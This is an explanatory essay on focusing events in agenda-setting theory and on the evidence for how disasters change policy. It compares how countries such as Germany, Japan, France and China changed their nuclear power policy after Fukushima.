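# Focusing events and why countries respond differently to the same disaster

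## What is a focusing event, and how could one change policy?

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within months Germany passed a law to close all of its own reactors by the end of 2022, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare, harmful event, such as a disaster, that the public and policymakers learn of at nearly the same time. Political scientists use the term in studying agenda setting, which is how some problems come to get a government's attention when it can deal with only a few at once. A focusing event can suddenly make a neglected problem a top priority. Whether the law then changes, and whether it changes the same way in different countries, also depends on many other factors.

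### Kingdon's three streams

The term "focusing event" comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. Kingdon described policymaking as much less orderly than the textbook view, in which a government notices a problem, compares the possible remedies and picks one. In his model, three streams of activity run at the same time, largely independently of one another (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*).

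The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about many of these through indicators, such as a rising unemployment rate, or through feedback on existing programmes. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may draft and revise for years with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream contains elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and politicians' view of the national mood.

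Indicators alone often fail to get a problem noticed. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon's remark that problems "need a little push", which a crisis or disaster can supply. If the push comes when a workable proposal is ready and the politics are favourable, a policy window opens for a short time. Somebody still has to connect the problem, the proposal and the politics. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, meaning advocates inside or outside government who have put time and energy into an idea and look for a problem to attach it to.

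One consequence is that the policies adopted after a focusing event were often proposed before it. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that the American political right had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission of inquiry was created more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004, well after the main policy response. The hijackers had exploited lax screening and cockpit doors that did not lock, but the attacks also revived many earlier proposals for aviation security, from better bomb detectors to tighter checks on airport staff.

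Kingdon also thought that a single event rarely works alone. It has to coincide with something else, such as a worry that people already have or a similar event close by in time. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. A second crash within a few months can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke.

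Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that splits the policy window in two. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur couples a problem to a proposal. The proposal then has to get through the legislature during the decision window, when vetoes or the balance of party seats can block it. A disaster can therefore open the agenda window even if the proposal lacks a majority.

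### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely. The term covered disasters, policymakers' personal experiences, and symbols that suddenly catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term to a definition with five elements, which researchers could use to identify and count focusing events.

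- The event is sudden. Nobody can plan a campaign around it beforehand, as one can around an election or a rally, so all sides begin looking for an explanation at once.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop working as focusing events.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm. This wording lets in near misses.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. An air crash kills many people in one place, whereas road accidents kill a few at a time all over the country, which is why flying produces more focusing events than driving although it is safer.
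- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Officials who would rather keep the matter quiet get no head start.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because an event can have every feature in this list and still not focus anybody's attention. How "focal" an event was becomes clear only afterwards, and Birkland's own work looked for effects over the following two years. The term helps in comparing countries because researchers can select events by their features, then count how many had an effect and how many did not. If they selected only disasters that had changed policy, they could not tell how often disasters do so.

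Here is how four kinds of event fare against the definition. The last row follows the scoring by DeLeo and colleagues.

| Event | Sudden | Rare | Harm, or a sign of harm to come | Concentrated | Known to all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large earthquake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Chiefly a sign | Yes | Yes |
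| COVID-19 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An earthquake clearly fits the definition because it comes without warning, strikes one place, and everybody hears of it at the same time. The spill from the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska, fits just as well, and it also changed policy, which the definition does not require. Birkland found that public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The amount of oil only partly explains the spill's influence. The oil covered birds and beaches in a place that Americans thought of as pristine wilderness, and television could show the damage in real time. Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when the pictures would have been harder to spread.

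Three Mile Island is harder to classify as a focusing event. A reactor at the Pennsylvania plant lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. It meets the definition because possible future harm counts, but people can disagree about what harm was possible. Supporters of nuclear power argued that the accident was a success because the plant's layered safety systems had worked. Opponents could see it as a disaster narrowly avoided. Neither side had visible evidence like the oiled birds from the spill, and Birkland found the accident's political results less concrete than the spill's.

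Birkland's earlier theory implied that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer and so narrows the debate about remedies. By 2019, cases like these had led Birkland to think this at best incomplete, because a large event soon becomes a symbol and people give it whatever meaning suits their aims. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. If people in one country can interpret an event in so many ways, we have little reason to expect two countries to interpret it the same way.

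DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, although many commentators called it one. It was not sudden in the way a plane crash is, since it took weeks to get from its identification in Wuhan in December 2019 to community spread in the United States in late February. It was also global. And officials, they argue, knew of it at least a week before the general public. This last point is the weakest, because by the dates they give, the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak on 6 January 2020, a day before the American public health agency activated its emergency structure. Better evidence for their case is that widespread coverage began only in February and March.

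Yet the pandemic dominated the agenda as much as any focusing event could. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and related them to the number of cases in each outbreak. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the newspaper. These percentages probably understate the model's results, because its coefficients of 0.706 and 3.394 would mean a doubling and a thirtyfold rise under the logarithmic link that is usual in such models. Both sets of estimates are based on only nine months of COVID-19 data.

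The paper concludes that slow indicators and sudden events lie on a continuum. When cases pile up fast enough, the public stops following the count and reacts to milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death, as if each were a single event. The paper sorts outbreaks by how fast cases accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, the usual pattern for a focusing event. Avian influenza was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was fast and long, and it opened several policy windows one after another. So an event can dominate politics without meeting Birkland's definition, and the theory's predictions about short windows may not apply to it.

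### What a shock does to those in charge

Two other theories deal with the same shocks but put the weight elsewhere.

Baumgartner and Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why policy usually changes in small steps but occasionally changes sharply. For long periods, a small group of insiders holds what they call a policy monopoly, controlling both how people define an issue and which institutions decide it. Most issues stay with specialists, who can work on many at once. A burst of attention, usually critical, moves an issue into general politics, where leaders can handle only a few issues at a time. New participants bring new definitions of the problem, and the insiders may lose their monopoly.

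American nuclear power had such a monopoly, made up of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and oversaw the technology, and a single joint committee of Congress. Baumgartner and Jones, whose account Birkland follows, found that the monopoly had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Several congressional committees and a new regulator had taken over, and nuclear energy's image had changed from cheap and safe to risky. People can therefore credit a disaster with a change that was already well under way.

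The advocacy coalition framework focuses on the people who fight over a policy. According to Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, officials, interest groups, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs about an issue form lasting coalitions. An issue usually has two to five of these, and one tends to dominate for a decade or more. Members filter new information through their existing beliefs and overestimate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, so evidence seldom changes anyone's basic beliefs.

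A shock can still change policy by shifting public support, money and access to decision-makers to a coalition that had been losing. In the original version of the framework, a shock from outside the field was necessary for major change but not sufficient, because somebody skilful also had to exploit it. Sabatier and Weible later added other routes, including a negotiated settlement between exhausted opponents and an internal shock, meaning a disaster within the field itself. An internal shock also looks like a failure of the dominant coalition's own policies, so it raises doubts among that coalition's members and makes the minority more confident in its existing views.

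An accident abroad doesn't fit neatly into either category. Sabatier and Weible define a policy field by both its subject and its territory, and for a German or French official, the Fukushima accident was within the subject but outside the territory. Opponents of nuclear power had reason to treat it as evidence about reactors in general, including those at home, while the industry had reason to treat it as evidence about Japan.

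An investigator who follows Baumgartner and Jones would ask whether the disaster drew enough attention to bring outsiders into the decision, while one who follows Sabatier and Weible would ask whether a rival coalition existed before the disaster and what condition it was in. Both theories could be right about the same case, and under either one, the size of the disaster does not determine the outcome.

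### How long attention lasts

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) gives the best-known account of how public interest fades, a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts may be alarmed but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise what a solution would cost, and that the problem often arises from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored. Finally, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

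Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do typically harm a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and offer no lasting excitement. A reactor accident that harms one district of a distant country seems to fit this description, at least for people in other countries.

Because of this cycle, people who want change have to act while the public is still alarmed. Opponents can call for careful study and wait until the costs of change become clear, which is how Birkland describes the American gun lobby's position after school shootings.

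The agencies and programmes that governments create during a period of alarm tend to survive after interest fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of American federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas it compared, which included defence, welfare and transport, such activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is probably too high, because the "1930s" began in March 1933 and the "1970s" ran to the middle of 1982, giving the later periods more time to collect events. Reorganising an agency is also not the same as changing what it does. Still, the pattern agrees with Downs's expectation that attention drops from its peak without falling back to where it started.

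### Attention, agenda, policy and learning

Saying that a disaster "had an impact" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about a disaster's impact often mean different ones.

Attention is the easiest effect to produce. It is the amount of notice that the media, the public or politicians give to a problem, and most disasters produce some. Agenda change is a change in which problems, or which aspects of a problem, policymakers discuss. DeLeo and colleagues say this happens when an event leads government to explore what it might do about the failures the event revealed, although their own measure, mentions in the *Congressional Record*, is closer to plain attention. The aspect people discuss can affect the agenda. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to artificial intelligence on social media influenced Congress's agenda when people discussed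 the economic side of the technology but not when they discussed its ethics.

Policy change means a change in law, regulation, budget or programme. Even intense attention does not always produce it. School shootings in the United States regularly capture the political agenda but do not often lead to new policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause. After Columbine, Congress did pass funding for school security and violence prevention, along with harsher penalties. These were among the few tools available to it.

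Policy learning is harder to show. It is a change in policy based on a new understanding of why the event happened or what would prevent another. DeLeo and colleagues take their terms from the political scientist Peter May. Instrumental learning is about policy tools, such as whether double hulls keep oil in tankers or whether a different rule would work better. Social learning is about the problem itself, its causes and how to define it, and may lead people to ask whether oil should be shipped out of Alaska at all. Birkland makes a similar distinction, using terms from organisational research, between single-loop learning, in which people adjust the means, and double-loop learning, in which they question the end.

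A government can pass new laws after a disaster without learning from it or trying to prevent the next one. Between March and the third quarter of 2020, the US Congress enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19, one of them worth two trillion dollars. DeLeo and colleagues read all eleven and found relief, testing, treatment and looser rules for existing programmes, but nothing designed to prevent the next pandemic. The closest thing to learning was a change to the Paycheck Protection Program, a new loan scheme. Small businesses complained about its terms, and Congress changed them within months.

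Learning often lags behind, perhaps because policy windows close quickly and learning is slow. Sabatier and Weible reckon that it may take ten years or more and mostly affects the details. If these claims are right, a government that acts before the window closes will act largely on what its officials and advocates believed before the disaster.

### Convergence and divergence

Two countries converge if the gap between their positions on the same scale is smaller after the event than before it, and diverge if the gap is larger. If their positions are *a* and *b*, the gap is |*a* − *b*|. For a larger group of countries, the measure is the spread of their positions.

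The direction in which each country's policy moves doesn't determine whether the policies become more alike. Suppose the strictness of nuclear safety rules is scored from 0 to 100. If one country goes from 50 to 80 after an accident and its neighbour goes from 40 to 50, both have tightened their rules, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 30. If one country instead relaxes its rules from 70 to 60 while another tightens from 20 to 30, they have moved in opposite directions, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 30.

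Researchers need to measure the gap between countries separately for attention, beliefs and policy, because the three can change in different ways. Newspapers in two countries may both keep a foreign reactor accident on the front page for a month, which narrows any difference in attention. But their publics may come to differ more than before on whether such an accident could happen at home, and only one parliament may legislate.

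Whether two countries appear to converge can also depend on whether the gap between them is measured as a difference or a ratio. If one country raises its spending on reactor safety from 10 million to 20 million while another goes from 40 million to 60 million, the difference grows from 30 million to 40 million, but the ratio falls from 4:1 to 3:1. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim of convergence means little without a stated measure.

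Countries' policies may also have been diverging or converging before the disaster. A useful comparison is therefore between the gap after the disaster and the gap that earlier trends would have produced. Someone who compared American nuclear policy only at the start and end of the 1970s would have attributed to Three Mile Island a decline that began years before the accident.

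## How often do disasters change policy?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often disasters change policy. Researchers have measured attention more often than laws, and most have studied one disaster at a time. The few systematic counts suggest that disasters often change what politicians discuss, but that better national policy does not generally follow.

### Testimony to Congress

In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland measured agenda change by coding testimony to US congressional committees about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded whether the testimony dealt with a specific event, what its main topic was, and how positive or negative its tone was.

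Specific events took up 39 percent of the testimony on oil spills but only 17 percent on nuclear power. The average tone score, which is lower when testimony is more negative, fell from −0.06 to −0.42 for earthquakes and from −0.06 to −0.46 for oil spills. The dominant topic changed in every field except hurricanes, but the tone hardly changed for nuclear power.

Birkland gives two reasons for these differences. One is whether an organised policy community, meaning specialists, officials and campaigners who work on the problem between disasters, is ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers could bring proposals for safer buildings to a hearing on an earthquake. Hurricanes also did plenty of damage but had no comparable group, and the hearings after hurricanes stayed on the same topic. The other reason is visible harm, such as a collapsed road or an oiled beach.

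This explanation fits all four fields, but four are too few to test it properly. Only hurricanes combine visible harm with no organised community, and only nuclear power has an organised community without visible harm. The two also differ in many other ways. Committee chairs choose their witnesses, so testimony may become more negative because they invite more critics. That would still be a change in the agenda, but it would be weak evidence that experts had changed their minds and no evidence that Congress then passed a law.

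### The *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989, but it had done much of the legislative work beforehand. Members had argued for years over whether a federal law should override stricter state rules on who pays for a spill. In 1986 Congress had created a fund to cover clean-up costs but had not authorised spending from it. The Act, which the president signed in August 1990, let the states keep their stricter rules and authorised spending from the fund. It also raised the limits on shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls.

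Other accidents also helped the bill pass. While Congress was still working on it, one tanker spilled oil off California in February 1990 and another caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico that June. This makes it hard to tell how much of the Act was due to the *Exxon Valdez* alone. The *Exxon Valdez* spill clearly affected the timing, since the long deadlock ended within seventeen months. It probably affected the content too, because outrage at the industry made weak liability rules harder to defend.

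The accident at Three Mile Island caused no visible damage, but organised supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already been fighting each other for years. It changed how the regulator and the industry worked, but Congress passed no law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act.

### Why famous disasters mislead

The *Exxon Valdez* is famous partly because it changed the law. It spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil, too little to rank among the thirty largest tanker spills. The *Atlantic Empress* spilled more than seven times as much off Tobago in 1979, but few people outside the shipping industry remember it. A study of "important oil spills" would very likely include the *Exxon Valdez* and miss the *Atlantic Empress*.

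Even if every case study is accurate, the literature as a whole can overstate how often disasters change policy, because of how researchers select their cases. Suppose 1,000 disasters occur and 50 of them, or 5 percent, lead to a major policy change. Researchers write case studies of half of those 50, because they make good stories, and of one in fifty of the rest. The literature then contains 25 disasters that changed policy and 19 that did not, so a reader would conclude that disasters change policy 57 percent of the time.

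The same thing can happen in studies of attention. Crellin and MacNeil (2026), in *“Focusing Events” and Public Attention to Climate Change in Australia*, found the highest peaks in Australian Google searches about climate change between 2004 and 2022 and looked for the events behind them. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of event cause peaks, but not how often a bushfire or a flood causes one, because it leaves out the fires and floods that caused no peak.

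Studies are much less likely to mistake a rare outcome for a normal one if they include events that did not have the effect being studied, as Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event allows. Amber Boydstun and colleagues, as described in UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, matched pairs of similar events in which one set off at least a week of saturation coverage and the other did not. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* examines two centuries of Swiss flood management to see which extreme floods led to new policy and which did not. Both studies are still limited to events that somebody thought worth recording.

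### Natural hazards in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) made the broadest attempt to include disasters that were not followed by policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, they found that countries generally did not improve their policies for reducing disaster risk after suffering more frequent or more severe natural hazards than usual.

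Their measure of policy comes from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations agreement of 2005. Governments that took part reported their progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, giving themselves between 1 point for minor achievement and 5 for comprehensive achievement. The researchers averaged these scores for each country and calculated the change as

Δ*P* = *P*(2011–2015) − *P*(2007–2011).

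The study took its hazard data from an international database of 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. It divided each country's figures for events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011 by that country's long-term averages. A score of 2 for deaths means that hazards killed people at twice the country's usual rate. This is reasonable, because a flood that would shock Denmark might be ordinary in Bangladesh. Most of the 10,976 events therefore serve only to establish what was normal, and the test itself covers eight years of policy reports.

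About three quarters of the countries reported better policy in the second period than in the first. A researcher who picked one of the countries at random for a case study, and looked for progress after its latest flood, would probably have found some and might have credited the flood.

But the countries with worse hazards than usual did not improve more than the others. If anything, they improved slightly less, and the gap was widest for economic losses. The pattern was much the same whether the researchers defined "usual" over ten, twenty, thirty or forty years, and it held when they controlled for a country's income, its starting score and the type of hazard. These controls are fairly light, and Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between countries could be obscuring a relationship. Data on economic losses were also available for only 59 of the 85 countries.

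### What the null result can and cannot show

The result is strong evidence against the idea that governments generally improve their disaster policy in proportion to the harm they have just suffered, but much weaker evidence that disasters have no effect.

The most obvious problem is that governments scored their own policies. Random scoring errors would make a real relationship harder to see. Worse, a disaster might change how officials score. An official who has just watched a warning system fail may give it a lower score even while the government is replacing it, so the disaster would improve the policy but lower its score. The researchers checked the reports against other literature for only two countries, Chile and Swaziland (now Eswatini), which had reported the most improvement. They argue that governments had little reason to inflate their scores, since no money or penalty depended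 on them, but an honest official's standards could still change after a disaster.

The calculation could also miss quick responses, which we would expect if policy windows are short. If a government acted soon after a disaster in 2008, its new policy could already be in the 2007–2011 score, which the calculation treats as the starting point.

Most of these hazards were also not focusing events. An event qualified for the database if it killed ten people or affected a hundred, and the researchers included droughts and epidemics, which build up slowly. A study of all such events can find no general effect on policy even if sudden national disasters have a large one.

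Wanner (2020), in *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework*, also got a different answer from the same scores by comparing each report with the next one and sorting the changes into negative, negligible and positive. Countries were more likely to report progress after unusually high financial damage, or after hazards that affected a large share of the population. They were less likely to report it after unusually high death tolls, perhaps because the deadliest disasters overwhelm a government.

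Wanner's results are suggestive, but they come from a model with about twenty variables and only 112 observations from 64 countries. Reporting periods lasted about two years, so some of the improvements may have come before the disasters. Wanner was Nohrstedt's doctoral student and used the same policy scores, so their results differ mainly because their methods do. I would not rely much on any single coefficient in either study.

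Disasters can also change policy without improving it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the country worse at handling natural disasters. Local emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, given the scale of the attacks. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new Department of Homeland Security, and attention shifted from floods and storms to terrorism. The agency's decline had begun earlier in 2001, before the attacks, when the Bush administration scrapped a programme that helped communities limit damage from natural hazards.

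The September 2001 attacks were very influential by any count of policy changes, but they could have scored zero or less on a scale of progress in reducing natural disaster risk. Similarly, if some countries improve their policies after disasters and others make them worse, the average change may be close to zero even though policy has changed in many places.

### Repeated disasters

Counting disasters one at a time may also miss their combined effect. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, examined when American states adopted policies to buy out land that often floods. O'Donovan argues that a run of events can matter more than a single rare one, because each event makes it easier to agree on what the problem is and what to do about it. This differs from the usual theory, in which a focusing event works because it is rare.

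The evidence partly supports both views. Individual events could trigger a change in policy, as the usual theory predicts. O'Donovan also built indices of the disasters each state had experienced in the ten years before it changed its policy, and found that the total over the last three of those years seemed to matter too. This second finding is exploratory and needs testing on other data. If it holds up, a buyout programme credited to the most recent flood may also be a response to disasters in the few years before it.

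Experience is probably not enough without some ability to use it. O'Donovan's other article on the subject, *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, links learning after a failure to prior experience with the problem and to the capacity to learn.

Repeated disasters can also hinder reform. *The transformative potential of disasters* (Nohrstedt, 2022) describes four paths a society may take. It may change policy at once, or lose interest after a burst of activity. It may accumulate experience until reform comes years later, which is close to O'Donovan's idea. Or it may suffer so many disasters that relief and rebuilding leave no time for anything else, which researchers call the "tyranny of the urgent". A study that follows countries for only a few years would miss the slow reforms. And if frequent disasters lead to reform in some countries and hinder it in others, the two effects could cancel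 out in the average.

*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) turns the exhaustion argument into an economic model of climate policy. In the model, a disaster makes voters think that future disasters are more likely, which raises their demand for emissions cuts. But it also destroys output and creates a need for rebuilding, which makes those cuts harder to afford. If the second effect is larger, climate policy weakens even though voters are more concerned. A more severe disaster strengthens both effects, so it does not necessarily lead to stronger policy than a mild one.

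In 1990, for example, eight major storms hit Western Europe. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than twelve of their neighbours. Meanwhile, across Western Europe, public concern about global warming tended to rise more in countries where the storms had done more damage.

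Galanis and colleagues call this an illustration, and it is not a strong one. None of the sixteen countries had any such laws in the 1980s, so we learn little from the two groups having identical records before the storms. Counting laws also ignores how strong they are. Finland, in the group with fewer laws, introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990. Governments may also respond to a storm by improving flood defences, which the study does not count, instead of cutting emissions.

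The public can also tire of disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, compares Google searches for eighteen American hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. People searched significantly less for the later storms. The proposed explanation, "narrative numbing", is that an overload of information, misinformation and political conflict has made people less responsive to disasters and to the stories advocates tell about them.

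The comparison covers only six hurricanes in each period, so one exceptional storm could change the average a lot. It also cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from the effects of other changes in those years, including how people look for news. And it measures attention, but policy can change without much attention. If disasters do now get less attention, the older American evidence, including Birkland's, may overstate how much a disaster would change policy today.

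### Can an average hide rare, large effects?

Defenders of the focusing-event idea can reply that they always expected most disasters to leave policy unchanged and a few to change it a great deal, so an average over 85 countries is the wrong test.

The arithmetic supports them. In the study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, the changes in policy scores had a standard deviation of between 0.23 and 0.56 points, depending on the income group. Take 0.45 as a typical value, and suppose that half of the countries had been hit unusually hard. The standard error of the difference between the two halves would be about

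0.45 × √(1/42 + 1/43) ≈ 0.10.

Suppose that disasters raised the score by one point in one hard-hit country out of ten and had no effect in the other nine. The average for the hard-hit group would rise by 0.1, which is no larger than the standard error. The study would usually miss this effect, even though one point is more than Chile's whole improvement.

But a few big reforms after large disasters are not enough to show that disasters change policy, because big reforms also happen without them. Such reforms have to be more common after disasters than at other times. Nohrstedt and colleagues picked out two pairs of countries that show how difficult this is to judge. The countries in each pair have similar income and broadly similar exposure.

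| Country | Hazard measure | Harm relative to the country's 30-year average | Change in policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Economic losses | 5.47 | 0.85 |
| Japan | Economic losses | 3.40 | 0 |
| Swaziland | People affected | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Cabo Verde | People affected | 0.94 | 0.35 |

Swaziland reported the largest policy improvement of all the countries, even though hazards had affected fewer people there than usual. Chile reported the second-largest after a very large earthquake in 2010, which looks like a textbook focusing event. No one could have told from the policy scores alone which of the two countries had just had a catastrophe.

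The claim that disasters have large effects in some places is stronger if it comes with a prediction of where. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) did something close to this. It linked 673 disasters to 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Overall, the number and severity of disasters had little influence on what cities did. But in countries with stable politics, or with officials appointed on merit, cities took more measures against a type of hazard after it had caused larger economic losses. The researchers found no significant effect of losses in countries that scored low on these qualities, and deaths made little difference anywhere.

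The average effect can be close to zero even if disasters have a real effect in some places. The city data have their own selection problem, since over half of the cities were in high-income countries. Rich countries also have more property to lose and more capable governments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the losses from the effect of being rich.

The results also depend on what researchers count as policy. Japan scores zero in the table although the period includes the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, one of the costliest disasters in history. The score covers only measures to reduce disaster risk. Nohrstedt points out in Uppsala University's press release about the 85-country study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, that the same disaster led Japan to change its energy policy and rely less on nuclear power.

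## What did countries do about nuclear power after Fukushima?

Japan's turn away from nuclear power was only one of many national responses to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Researchers have compared these responses more closely than those to any other disaster. The earthquake and tsunami killed over 18,000 people. The reactor accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, although its radiation killed few people, if any. Television showed the explosions at the plant live around the world, so governments were reacting to the same event at nearly the same time.

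### The decisions of 2011 to 2013

Most of the facts in this table come from *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), in which the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reviewed six years of national decisions. The information on the Swiss and Italian votes comes from Chien's *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape?* (2013). A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large reactor.

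| Country | Just before March 2011 | Decisions, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 54 reactors, just under 30% of electricity; plan of June 2010 to reach about 50% by 2030 | September 2012: cabinet decides on a phase-out. December 2012: it loses the election. September 2013: last running reactor goes offline |
| Germany | 17 reactors; phase-out law of 2002, then a 2010 extension of 12 years on average | 14 March 2011: three-month moratorium. Summer 2011: law closes eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022 |
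| Switzerland | Five reactors, 40% of electricity; plans for replacements under review | May–June 2011: cabinet, then lower house (101 to 54), back a phase-out by 2034 |
| Italy | No reactors since 1990; 2009 law to return, aiming at 25% of electricity by 2030 | March 2011: one-year moratorium. June 2011: 94% vote against nuclear power in a referendum |
| Belgium | Seven reactors; phase-out law of 2003, then a 2009 plan to run the three oldest for ten more years | Late 2011: new government returns to the phase-out. July 2012: it lets one of the three run until 2025 |
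| Taiwan | Six reactors; two more under construction at Lungmen | November 2011: plan to close the six at the age of 40, between 2018 and 2025. March 2013: government proposes a referendum on Lungmen |
| France | 58 reactors, about 75% of electricity | 2011: safety reviews. 2012: new president adopts a goal of 50% by 2025 |
| UK | Government support for new reactors | July 2011: parliament approves a list of sites. October 2013: outline deal for a new plant at Hinkley Point |
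| US | 104 reactors, about 20% of electricity; applications for more | Early 2012: licences for four new reactors, and orders for safety upgrades |
| China | Target of 80 GW by 2020 | March 2011: freeze on approvals. October 2012: new target of 58 GW by 2020, with stricter rules on design |
| Russia | Large expansion planned | Expansion continues |
| India | 20 reactors; aim of 25% of electricity by 2050 | Expansion continues. October 2013: a new plant at Kudankulam starts up after protests had delayed it |

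Half of the countries in the table decided to leave nuclear power or, in Italy's case, not to return to it. But the table includes nearly every country that made such a decision. Most of the roughly thirty countries that had operating reactors kept their policies.

Countries with similar policies on paper also did very different things with their reactors. Italy had none to close, and Switzerland closed none in these three years. Germany shut eight immediately but kept nine running. *After the Fukushima Disaster* (Watanabe, 2016) dates the Japanese cabinet's decision to phase out nuclear power to September 2012. In April 2014, a new government adopted an energy plan that kept nuclear power as an important source of electricity. Yet Japan's reactors generated nothing that year, because they could not restart until they had passed a new regulator's tests. Germany was therefore producing far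 more nuclear power than Japan, even though it had a law to abandon nuclear power and Japan had given up its plan to do so.

The shutdown was expensive for Japan, which replaced the lost electricity mainly with imported fossil fuels. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, electricity prices rose by 20 percent for households and 30 percent for industry, and greenhouse gas emissions at the end of 2012 were 9 percent above their 2010 level. Only five reactors had restarted by December 2016, although government policy had favoured restarts for more than two years.

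China kept expanding nuclear power after Fukushima, but a safety review and stricter rules changed what it built and when. Its government never considered giving up nuclear power, and researchers usually count it among the countries that carried on. But calling its response "no change" can be misleading, because it cut its 2020 target by 22 GW, more than the capacity of Germany's entire fleet. The cut was mostly a delay, since international projections of Chinese capacity in 2035 did not fall. China's operating capacity still doubled between 2012 and 2015, from 12.8 to 26.7 GW.

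The US nuclear regulator issued orders in March 2012 based on lessons from the accident. Chien calls this policy learning without a change of policy. In the terms used earlier, it was instrumental learning, since American officials looked for better ways to run reactors without reconsidering whether to have them. British energy policy changed even less. *Climate policies after Fukushima*, which compares the UK with Japan and Germany, describes a muted British debate and essentially no change in policy.

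### How much did Fukushima change?

How much Germany's policy changed after Fukushima depends on the starting date for the comparison. A 2002 law passed by a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of all 17 reactors, which pushed the end of German nuclear power well into the 2030s. Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that the moratorium of March 2011 suspended this extension, which the same government had approved six months earlier.

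German policy reversed dramatically between February and August 2011, removing more than a decade of planned reactor operation. Compared with the policy in 2009, though, the final closing date was almost the same, and the main difference was that eight old reactors closed early. The extension might not have lasted even without the accident, because the Social Democrats opposed it and were back in government by the end of 2013. In that case, the accident brought forward a reversal that was already fairly likely.

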